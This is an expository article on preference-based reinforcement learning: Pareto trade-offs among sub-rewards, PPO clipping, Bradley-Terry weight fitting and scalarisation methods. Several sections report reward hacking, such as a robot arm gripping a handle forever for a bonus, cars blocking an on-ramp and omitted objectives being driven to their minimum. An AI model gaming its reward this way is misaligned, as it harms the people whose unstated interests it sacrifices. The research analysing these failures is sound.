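# Pareto-based regularisation of policy updates in preference-based reinforcement learning

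## Preferences, sub-rewards and Pareto trade-offs

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine's behaviour on a reward inferred from comparisons, usually made by people, between behaviours. It suits tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write a formula for it. A typical case is a robot arm learning to open a door. The person watching wants the arm to open the door, move smoothly and not waste energy. One way to capture this is to build the reward from three sub-rewards, for progress with the door, smoothness and energy saving, and to learn from the comparisons how much each should count. Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, argue that most control tasks involve a balance of this sort, and design their training method, Policy Optimization via Pareto Regularization (POPR), around it.

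The next update may have to trade one sub-reward against another. Suppose the arm has learned to grab the handle and yank. A small controller change that makes it pull harder raises the progress score and lowers the other two, while a change that makes it gentler does the reverse. A weighted sum of the sub-rewards (linear scalarisation) determines which change to make, but the total doesn't show which sub-rewards fell.

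### How a policy changes

A policy $\pi_\theta$ is a rule that turns the current state $s$ (joint angles, the position of the handle) into probabilities over actions $a$ (motor commands). It is normally a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 shrinking the later ones. Training tries to raise the expected return

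$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ from a batch of recorded behaviour and take a step uphill. The usual estimate is

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where the advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action $a_t$ was than the policy's average from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so.

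The estimate is only trustworthy near the policy that produced the data, so a large step can wreck a policy that was working. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the most common remedy, known as PPO. For each recorded action it tracks a ratio $\rho_t$, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that collected the data. The ratio starts each round of updates at 1, and PPO maximises

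$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20% likelier than it was under the old policy. An action with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum preserves the gradient so that the update can correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, largely because the unclipped version scored very low on one task.

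Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simple Policy Optimization* that clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio further but does not bound it. A clipped sample has zero gradient, so it cannot bring its own ratio back if updates driven by other samples push it further out. They cite earlier measurements in which ratios reached 40 on some tasks.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, an algorithm for continuous control that reuses stored experience and maximises reward plus the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions.

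### From comparisons to a reward

All of this assumes a reward. The standard way to get one from people goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The system picks pairs of short clips from recordings of the current policy acting in its environment. For each pair, a person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network $\hat r$ learns a reward that fits these choices, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r$, and the cycle repeats with clips from the improved policy. A policy trained on a fixed reward can exploit errors in that reward, but Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. Their clips lasted one or two seconds and the average answer took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between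 half an hour and five hours of human time.

The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of $\hat r$ over the steps of a clip $\sigma$. The model gives the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ as

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)}+e^{R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

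Equal totals give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting $\hat r$ means minimising the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded answers, with a tie counting as half a vote each way. *PrefMoE* (2026) still starts from the same formula and loss.

The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to zero mean and constant spread before training on it.

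The model also assumes that a single number sums up each clip. This is a problem if one clip shows the door being opened quickly but jerkily and the other shows it being opened slowly but smoothly, because a person may be unable to choose between them. Christiano and colleagues dropped such pairs from the data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) objects that a refusal to choose is informative, since it can show where two objectives conflict, and proposes a model that treats "incomparable" as a separate answer.

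Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary kind of comparison but write the reward as $r_\omega=\sum_i \omega_i r_i$, where the weight vector $\omega$ has non-negative entries summing to one, and fit $\omega$ to the person's choices. This still gives one scalar reward, but its parts can be seen separately, and each has its own return.

### What counts as a best trade-off

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the expected return under sub-reward $i$ alone. A policy then has a vector of returns, $\mathbf{J}(\theta)=(J_1(\theta),\dots,J_m(\theta))$. Two such vectors can't always be ranked, so we use a partial ordering. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every sub-reward and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto set*, and their return vectors make up the *Pareto front*. Liu and colleagues use "front" for the policies themselves, a looser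 but fairly common usage.

Here are four door-opening policies with invented returns, higher being better in every column:

| Policy | Progress | Smoothness | Energy saving | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, yanks the handle | 9 | 4 | 3 | none |
| B, pulls steadily | 6 | 8 | 6 | none |
| C, barely moves | 4 | 6 | 9 | none |
| D, pulls with a hesitation | 5 | 7 | 5 | B |

B beats D on all three counts, so no weight vector can make D the best choice. D's three values sum to 17 and A's to 16, so equal weights rank D above A, even though no policy dominates A. A weighted sum can thus rank a dominated policy above an undominated one. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A ranks first, at 6.8 against 6.4 for B.

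A policy on the Pareto front isn't necessarily useful either. An arm that never moves uses the least energy possible, and if every other behaviour uses more, none of them dominates it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that a solution can be technically Pareto-optimal and still unacceptable on a task that matters.

Checking dominance against every possible policy is out of the question for a neural network, so algorithms rely on a local test. A point $\theta$ is *Pareto-stationary* if there are non-negative numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$, summing to one, for which

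$$\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)=0.$$

*Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning* (Ma, Du and Matusik, 2020) states the condition for losses $f_i$ to be minimised, as does much of the optimisation literature. Setting $f_i=-J_i$ gives the form used here. The condition rules out any small change that raises every return to first order. Such a change $d$ would have a positive inner product with every gradient, so $\sum_i\alpha_i\langle\nabla J_i,d\rangle$ would be positive, but the equation makes this sum zero.

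Every Pareto-optimal point passes this test when the returns are differentiable, but so do many points that are not Pareto-optimal. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that if all the losses are convex, a stationary point is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other point improves every objective at once. If the losses are all strictly convex, the point is Pareto-optimal. These guarantees don't cover neural-network policies, whose losses are generally not convex.

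Stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient, and a policy can easily be stationary without being optimal. Suppose the door task has a fourth sub-reward, a bonus for a fully open door, and the untrained arm never gets close to earning it. The bonus is flat around the starting parameters, so its gradient is zero. Setting its $\alpha$ to one and the rest to zero satisfies the equation, so the untrained policy is already Pareto-stationary, even if a slight adjustment would improve progress, smoothness and energy use together.

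### When gradients conflict

Away from stationary points, the angle between the gradients of two sub-rewards indicates how improving one affects the other. A small step of size $\eta$ along $\nabla J_i$ changes $J_j$ by roughly $\eta\langle\nabla J_i,\nabla J_j\rangle$. If this inner product is negative, a small step along either gradient reduces the other sub-reward, and the two gradients *conflict*.

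Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are $(3,0)$ for progress and $(-1,1)$ for smoothness. Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. Equal weights give the update $(1,\ 0.5)$, which raises progress but lowers smoothness. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give $(0.2,\ 0.7)$, which raises both. Gradients can therefore conflict before the policy reaches the Pareto set, and the problem may only be a poor choice of weights at that point.

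Conflicts are common in robotics. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs of reward terms whose gradients were more than 90 degrees apart. They found an average of 0.15 such pairs over training for flying a quadcopter, 2.32 for opening a drawer with a Franka arm, and 30.71 for a walking-and-handling task with the Digit humanoid. It is less clear how much these conflicts matter. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed projecting conflicting gradients away from each other, but they also say that conflict does no harm on its own, since the averaged gradient still points the right way for the total. The drawer results support this. GCR-PPO, the method of Munn and colleagues, removes conflicts by projection, and its return on that task was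 98.98 against 98.73 for ordinary PPO, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

### What separating the sub-rewards changes

It is tempting to think that computing one gradient per sub-reward must already be an improvement on computing one for the total. For a fixed weight vector it isn't, because expectation and differentiation are both linear:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\omega=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i\omega_i r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_i\omega_i J_i=\sum_i\omega_i\nabla_\theta J_i.$$

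Adding three exact gradients with the weights $\omega$ gives the same update as adding the rewards with those weights first. The same is true of advantages. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "early scalarization" for methods that give PPO only the combined advantage. Up to this stage of the calculation, combining early doesn't change the result. Keeping the objectives separate can matter only if a later step is non-linear, or if the algorithm does something with the separate gradients other than add them with the same fixed weights.

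PPO's clipping is one such non-linear step. Suppose an action has become 30% more likely than under the old policy, and its weighted advantages are +3 for progress, −2 for energy and 0 for smoothness. The combined advantage is +1, so with $\epsilon=0.2$ ordinary PPO clips the sample and its gradient is zero. GCR-PPO clips each term separately, so the progress term has zero gradient but the energy term stays active, and the update lowers the action's probability. Given the same advantages, the two procedures agree exactly at the start of a round, when every probability ratio equals 1, and diverge as the policy moves.

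Rescaling rewards before summing them can also give a different result from rescaling their sum. Language-model training often compares several responses to one prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both tests. If the rewards are summed first, the second response gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. If each reward is rescaled first, passing both tests gives twice the advantage of passing one. *GDPO* (2026) builds a training method on this distinction.

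Separating reward terms is not an advantage by default. Munn and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that estimated and clipped each term separately without resolving conflicts between them. Its returns averaged 2.1% higher than ordinary PPO's on 13 standard tasks, but 12% lower on two families of harder custom tasks. Any benefit must therefore come mostly from what an algorithm does with the gradients afterwards.

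POPR regularises updates along the Pareto set by adding a tangent direction to the ordinary policy gradient. A tangent direction is a parameter change that stays on the Pareto set to first order. The more familiar regulariser, which *PEAR* (2025) describes as part of a standard language-model training objective, is a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy. This penalty grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the reference, regardless of which sub-rewards gain or lose. The tangent direction instead depends on the sub-rewards and does not pull the policy back towards a fixed one.

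## Learning sub-rewards and their weights from comparisons

The quality of the sub-rewards limits the quality of the tangent direction. Liu and colleagues use a large language model to write the sub-rewards as separate functions, drawing on its general knowledge of the task. Human comparisons are then needed only to fit the weight vector, which has two free numbers when there are three sub-rewards. Training starts from equal weights and alternates between fitting the weights to people's choices and updating the policy.

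### Sub-rewards written as code

Language models can write usable rewards. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a model receives a goal in plain language and a compact description of the environment, then writes a complete reward function as a program. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained with these rewards matched or beat those trained with expert-written rewards in both success rate and learning speed. The model can also revise the code based on people's comments about the resulting behaviour.

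The numbers inside the code are less reliable. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, describe a language model that set the target torso height of a four-legged robot to 0.3 metres and, when asked why, answered that the value was arbitrary. Their own method, Self-Alignment, runs without human involvement. The language model breaks the task into steps, lists dos and don'ts for each, and writes a Python reward function in which every number is an adjustable parameter. A policy trains on that reward. The language model then ranks a sample of the policy's attempts using a text list of their measured features, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters wherever this ranking disagrees with the reward function's. Zeng and colleagues chose rankings because language models are better at telling outcomes apart than at picking exact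 values.

Liu and colleagues do use human comparisons, but the comparisons adjust less of the reward. They can change the weight on a smoothness term but can't correct a badly chosen threshold inside it.

### Fitting the weights

Let $S_i(\sigma)$ be the total of sub-reward $i$ over a clip $\sigma$, its sub-return. For a pair of clips, write $x_i=S_i(\sigma^1)-S_i(\sigma^2)$. The clips' total rewards then differ by $\omega\cdot x=\sum_i\omega_i x_i$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

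$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega\cdot x}}.$$

This is logistic regression without an intercept. The inputs are the differences in sub-returns, the output is the person's choice, and the coefficients must lie on the simplex, the set of all allowed weight vectors.

Suppose the first clip scores 2 higher on progress and 1 lower on smoothness than the second, so $x=(2,-1)$, and the current weights are $(0.6,\ 0.4)$. The difference in total reward is $0.6\times2-0.4\times1=0.8$, which gives a preference probability of 0.69. If the person picks the first clip, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is $(0.69-1)\,x$, or about $(-0.62,\ 0.31)$. A descent step therefore raises the progress weight and lowers the smoothness weight. The loss is convex in $\omega$ and the simplex is a convex set, so every local minimum is a global one.

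Only pairs that involve a trade-off reveal much about the weights. If the first clip scores higher on both sub-rewards, it has the higher total reward under every weight vector. If a person who answers without error picks the first clip when $x=(2,-1)$, they must give progress a weight above 1/3. If they then reject the first clip of a pair with $x=(1,-2)$, that weight must also be below 2/3.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this geometry to choose questions. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and their algorithm constructs the next pair of outcomes to cut the remaining space roughly in half. With $n$ reward terms, the number of questions grows as $n\log\kappa$, where $\kappa=nR/\epsilon$ depends on the size $R$ of the initial search region and the tolerated error $\epsilon$. To get pairs that cut in the right place, they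 invent hypothetical outcomes instead of picking from recorded clips. The bound relies on consistent answers. One mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights, whereas in logistic regression it only pulls the estimate in the wrong direction.

### The missing scale

In ordinary logistic regression, the size of the coefficients shows how predictable the choices are. Large coefficients mean near-certain choices and small ones mean near-random choices. If the weights must sum to one, they can't all grow or shrink together to match how predictable the choices are, so the units of the sub-rewards determine the predicted certainty, whether or not it fits the data.

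Multiplying both sub-rewards in the example by 0.01 shrinks the difference to $(0.02,-0.01)$ and lowers the predicted probability from 69% to 50.2%. No weight vector can bring it above 50.5%. Worse, the loss is almost linear in $\omega$ when the differences are this small, and a linear function on the simplex has a minimum at a corner, so the fit will tend to put all the weight on one sub-reward even if the person cares about both.

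The usual remedy is to multiply $\omega\cdot x$ by an inverse temperature $\beta$, which Zeng and colleagues call the rationality coefficient. Choices are random when $\beta$ is zero and become deterministic as it grows. One can set $\beta$ by hand or estimate it from the same comparisons. To estimate it, one can fit a vector $v$ with non-negative entries and no constraint on their sum, and take $\beta=\sum_i v_i$ and $\omega=v/\beta$. The main text of Liu and colleagues' paper specifies neither $\beta$ nor a normalisation of the sub-rewards.

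The sub-rewards also need comparable units, or the weights are hard to interpret. If energy use differs by 200 joules between typical clips and progress by 0.1 metres, a weight of 0.01 on energy outweighs a weight of 0.99 on progress. Dividing each sub-reward by its standard deviation solves this, but the standard deviation changes as the policy improves. If the standard deviation of energy use halves and the normalisation is updated to match, the same weight makes each joule count twice as much. The scale should therefore stay fixed between fits to keep the meaning of the weights constant.

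### Other questions to ask

Liu and colleagues fix the sub-rewards and learn the weights, whereas Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, specify the weights and learn the sub-rewards. They ask a teacher which clip is better under a given weight vector, such as 0.7 for progress and 0.3 for smoothness. Since the weights are known, the answers can train a neural network that outputs the whole vector of sub-rewards. They prove that a perfect teacher who can answer under any weights provides enough information to recover a convex Pareto front completely. If the questions put all the weight on one objective at a time, the answers reveal dominance directly, and even policies that no weighted sum would select can be recovered.

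The experiments did not test whether people can act as the perfect teacher, because a script computed each answer from the true rewards. Drago and colleagues object that a person would have to put numbers on the objectives to answer such questions. That seems to me a fair complaint, since comparisons became popular because people find it hard to assign numbers.

Questions that put all the weight on one objective produce a separate label for each objective, such as which clip is smoother and which makes more progress. These questions are much easier to answer. Drago and colleagues cite language-model work that collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. But each pair needs one answer per objective, and the answers don't show how to trade the objectives off.

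The "incomparable" answer that Drago and colleagues propose is one of four, alongside "the first is better", "the second is better" and "they are equally good". Let $\delta$ be the vector of differences in utility between the clips, one entry for each of $d$ objectives, and let $\bar\delta$ be its average entry. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score (with some letters changed here to avoid clashes):

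$$h_{\succ}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\prec}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\text{equal}}=a,\qquad h_{\parallel}=k\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+b.$$

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants $a$ and $b$ reflect how readily the person calls clips equal or incomparable, and $k$ is the sensitivity to conflict. With two objectives and $a=0.5$, $b=0$ and $k=0.6$, a clip that leads by 2 on both objectives is preferred with probability 73%. If it leads by 2 on one and trails by 2 on the other, the probability of "incomparable" is 60%.

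The last score measures how much the differences vary in size, even when they all have the same sign, so a clip that is far ahead on one objective and level on the rest also scores as a conflict. A small $k$ keeps such cases from being labelled incomparable, but $k$ must be large enough to label real conflicts incomparable. A single $k$ can do both only with two or three objectives.

### Why the loss is not convex

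A reasonable model should meet some basic conditions. Preferring a clip should become the most likely answer as that clip's lead grows on every objective. "Equal" should be the most likely answer when the clips don't differ on any objective, and "incomparable" should become the most likely as a conflict between objectives grows without limit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these conditions has a loss that is convex in $\delta$ for all four answers.

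The proof uses a line through zero along which the objectives conflict, such as $\delta=(x,-x)$, and the assumption that every answer's loss, its negative log-probability, is convex.

1. "Incomparable" must be the likeliest of four answers at both ends of the line, so its probability tends to more than 1/4 at each end. Its loss therefore has a finite limit in both directions, and a convex function with that property is constant. Call the constant probability $p$.
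2. At $x=0$, "equal" must be likelier than "incomparable", so $p$ is below 1/2.
3. If "equal" kept a positive probability at one end, convexity would prevent that probability from falling on the way there from zero. It would then still exceed $p$ at that end, where "incomparable" is supposed to win. So it must vanish at both ends.
4. The two preference answers then share $1-p$ at each end. Neither can reach $p$, so each keeps more than $1-2p$, which is positive. Their losses also have finite limits in both directions, so their probabilities are constant too.
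5. With the other three constant, the probability of "equal" is constant, and hence zero everywhere. But it was supposed to be the largest at $x=0$.

Gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum. Drago and colleagues derive an error bound for such minima, which includes a term that grows with the frequency of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the global minimum by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives is still an open problem.

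### What the answers can identify

Even a perfect fit leaves some of the reward undetermined. The four scores depend on $\delta$ only through the sum of its entries and their spread around the average. Rotating $\delta$ around the line where all entries are equal changes neither, so the rotated objectives produce the same answers.

Drago and colleagues show that if utilities are linear in known features and the comparisons are varied enough, the sum of the objectives can be recovered, but the part that describes their conflict can be recovered only up to a scale factor. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of sub-rewards fit the comparisons equally well.

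A policy that is best for equal weights under the learned reward is also best for equal weights under the true one. For weights close enough to equal, the policy chosen under the learned reward is still Pareto-optimal under the true one. With two objectives, every policy the learned reward selects, whatever the weights, is best for some weighting of the true objectives, though parts of the true front may not be found. With three, the guarantee holds for weights less than half the distance from equal weights to a corner of the simplex, and is only approximate beyond that. With more than three, there is no useful guarantee for weights far from equal.

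Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the sub-rewards in advance. Varied comparisons then determine the weights, and the fitting problem stays convex. But this means they accept the shape of the Pareto front from the language model without checking it.

### How errors reach the policy

Among the invented door-opening policies, A, which yanks the handle, scores highest under weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If those are a person's true weights but the fit returns equal ones, training moves towards B, which pulls steadily. B is still on the Pareto front, but it scores 0.4 lower than A under the person's true weights. Further comparisons can correct this error. Small errors in the weights can sometimes cause larger losses, because a slight change in the weights can abruptly change which policy is best.

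Wrong sub-rewards distort the Pareto front. Suppose the language model rewards progress with a small bonus for every step the arm grips the handle. An arm that grips the handle and never opens the door collects this bonus indefinitely. This behaviour may well be undominated under the written sub-rewards, and the Pareto method will treat it as a legitimate trade-off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that treat a useful intermediate state as the goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate goal earns an average of $M/20$, which is higher than the average from pursuing the real goal. Even a small reward for the intermediate goal can therefore produce severe misalignment.

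A missing objective is harder to notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up a shared resource. They prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could raise its reward by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes.

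That need not be disastrous if the lowest value is tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when it is. Suppose that for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Then, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The converse also holds, so without the condition there is no such guarantee of harm. In their example, a content recommender has four attributes and the reward covers two. Whichever two it covers, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls sharply.

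If the door task has no sub-reward for care of the paintwork, a new policy could score (9.1, 4, 3) where A scores (9, 4, 3), gaining the extra 0.1 by scraping the door. The new policy dominates A on the listed sub-rewards, so a method that only rejects updates that lower one of them would accept the change despite the damage to the paint.

The comparisons don't necessarily expose the gap. If fast clips tend to be the ones that scrape the door, people will reject them, and the fit will lower the weight on progress. The arm then moves more slowly, which may reduce the scraping, but the weights now understate how much people care about speed. The theorem assumes relentless optimisation and strict competition for resources, and real training often stops earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person change the reward's attributes as the state changes. Refitting $\omega$ does less,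 because it only reweights the attributes already on the list.

Shi and Knox try to prevent omissions at the start by having the designer list the task's objectives and keep asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then chooses measurable quantities for the objectives. This is sensible advice, but an objective such as protecting the paintwork will still be left out if nobody thinks of it.

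### Repairing a wrong reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and trains a neural network on comparisons to add a correction to it. One of its four test environments is a pandemic simulator whose reward omits the political cost of lockdowns. The policy trained on this reward keeps heavy restrictions even when infections are low. In another environment, a reward for average speed leads automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp so nobody else can merge.

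The method compares behaviour from the policy trained on the current reward with behaviour from a reference policy, which need not be good. The loss discourages corrections where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. Where it ranked the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. Within the budgets tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four environments, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. The results average only three runs, and the preferences were simulated from the true reward. In a glucose-control task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

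### A few weights or a neural network

The case for learning only a handful of weights is strong when the list of sub-rewards is right, because there are few numbers to estimate and people can inspect them. The separate sub-returns also provide the separate gradients that POPR needs, which a single neural reward does not. Shi and Knox note that a sub-reward can itself be non-linear, which makes the linear weighting less restrictive. For example, the speed term can include a preference for moving quickly but never above half a metre per second. However, somebody has to choose that limit, and language models are unreliable at setting such limits.

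A neural reward can represent things that nobody wrote down. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) add a learned neural correction to a reward that exists before training. They rescale the original reward and keep the correction between −1 and 1 so that neither dominates. In simulated manipulation tasks, starting from a reward written by GPT-5 gave a higher success rate and faster learning than either a hand-written starting reward or an ordinary preference-based method with no starting reward. In a four-legged walking task, learning was slower with the GPT-5 reward than with the hand-written one. A script again answered the comparison queries.

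The combination seems to work best when the starting reward is roughly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested Cao and colleagues' approach on their badly misspecified rewards and found that it could fail to learn an adequate correction even from a large set of comparisons. A correction also makes the reward somewhat harder to interpret. It could enter the weighted sum as another sub-reward, but nobody could tell from its weight what it represented.

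I would start with the weights and use a neural reward as a check. I would fit both to the same comparisons and test them on held-out answers. If the neural reward predicts those answers much better, the list of sub-rewards probably lacks a term or contains a bad one, and adjusting the weights won't fix it.

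## Why training on one weighted reward can be unstable

### What a weighted sum can reach

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, for a broad class of policies, weighted sums can reach every good trade-off with the right weights, contrary to a long-standing objection. They consider tasks with finitely many states and actions, discounted returns, and stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The set of return vectors these policies can achieve is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

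One of their proofs uses the discounted frequency with which a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

Each return is linear in these frequencies. Averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. The third policy's returns are the averages of the other two policies' returns, so the set of achievable return vectors is convex. A Pareto-optimal return vector lies on the boundary of this set, where some flat surface touches the set without cutting into it. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives non-negative weights under which the vector is optimal. Conversely, any policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal.

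The old objection that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies does hold for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Suppose a task lasts one step and offers three actions with returns (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0). None dominates another. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the two outer actions score $10(1-w)$ and $10w$. The better of them always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the middle action, which scores 4. But a policy that picks each outer action half the time averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Once policies may be random, the middle action is no longer on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum should not select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be stochastic, but can miss some when they must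 be deterministic.

This assumes that only averages matter. Each attempt under the coin toss still yields (0, 10) or (10, 0), so a person who wants every attempt to be balanced may well prefer (4, 4).

Neural-network policies fall somewhere between these cases. A common policy for continuous control outputs an average action and a spread around it. If passing an obstacle on the left suits one objective and passing on the right suits the other, this policy can't pick one of the two at random, and their average runs into the obstacle. The returns such policies can achieve may not form a convex set, so a weighted sum can again miss undominated policies.

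Training can also get stuck in a local optimum, even with the right weights. Lu and colleagues show that if a policy stored as a table of action probabilities isn't optimal for any weights, even negative ones, small changes across several states can move its returns in any direction. In their two-state example, the two actions earn rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second, and the next state is random whatever the action. The policy starts in the first state with $\gamma=0.5$ and picks each action half the time. Raising the probability of the first action to 0.6 in the first state changes the returns by (−0.6, +0.6). Raising it to 0.9 in the second state changes them by (+1.0, −0.2). Each change alone lowers one return, but together they raise both by 0.4. A neural network shares parameters between states, so it may be unable to make both changes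 at once, and training can stall even though a better policy exists.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The main non-linear alternative looks at how far each return falls short of an ideal value. Tchebycheff scalarisation picks the policy that minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ \omega_i\,\big(z_i-J_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is slightly above the best return achievable on objective $i$ alone. In the three-action task, take $z=(10,10)$ for simplicity and equal weights. The outer actions have a largest weighted shortfall of 5 and the middle action has one of 3, so the middle action wins if policies must be deterministic. Qiu and colleagues prove that, over all positive weights, the solutions are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, for deterministic and stochastic policies alike. If the solution for some weights is unique, it is Pareto-optimal.

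The maximum has kinks, which make it awkward to optimise with gradients. The smooth version replaces it with $\tau\log\sum_i\exp\big(\omega_i(z_i-J_i)/\tau\big)$, which approaches the maximum as $\tau$ shrinks. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that in finite tasks this version has exactly one optimal return vector for each set of positive weights. The vector is Pareto-optimal and changes continuously with the weights, and its rate of change is bounded as long as no weight gets too close to zero.

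The algorithm turns the non-linear problem into a series of weighted sums. In each round it uses the gradient of the smooth objective at the current returns as the weights, so the objective with the largest weighted shortfall gets extra emphasis. It then improves the policy on the resulting scalar reward, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. On eight tasks with discrete actions, a neural-network version had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, which is the volume of return space that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. An ordinary weighted sum had an average rank of 4.25. The lead in expected utility, the average score over sampled preferences, was much smaller, with ranks of 3.12 and 3.88 and uncertainties of about half a rank.

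In preference-based learning, the Bradley-Terry fit estimates weights for a linear total, whereas Tchebycheff weights control how the shortfalls are balanced. Using the fitted weights in the Tchebycheff formula therefore optimises something other than what the comparisons measured.

### A small change in the weights

Suppose the achievable returns have corners at (0, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 0), with every mixture of them also achievable. With weights of 0.69 and 0.31, (7, 7) scores 7 and (10, 0) scores 6.9. With weights of 0.71 and 0.29, (7, 7) scores 7 and (10, 0) scores 7.1. Changing the first weight by 0.02 therefore moves the optimum from (7, 7) to (10, 0), and the second return drops from 7 to 0.

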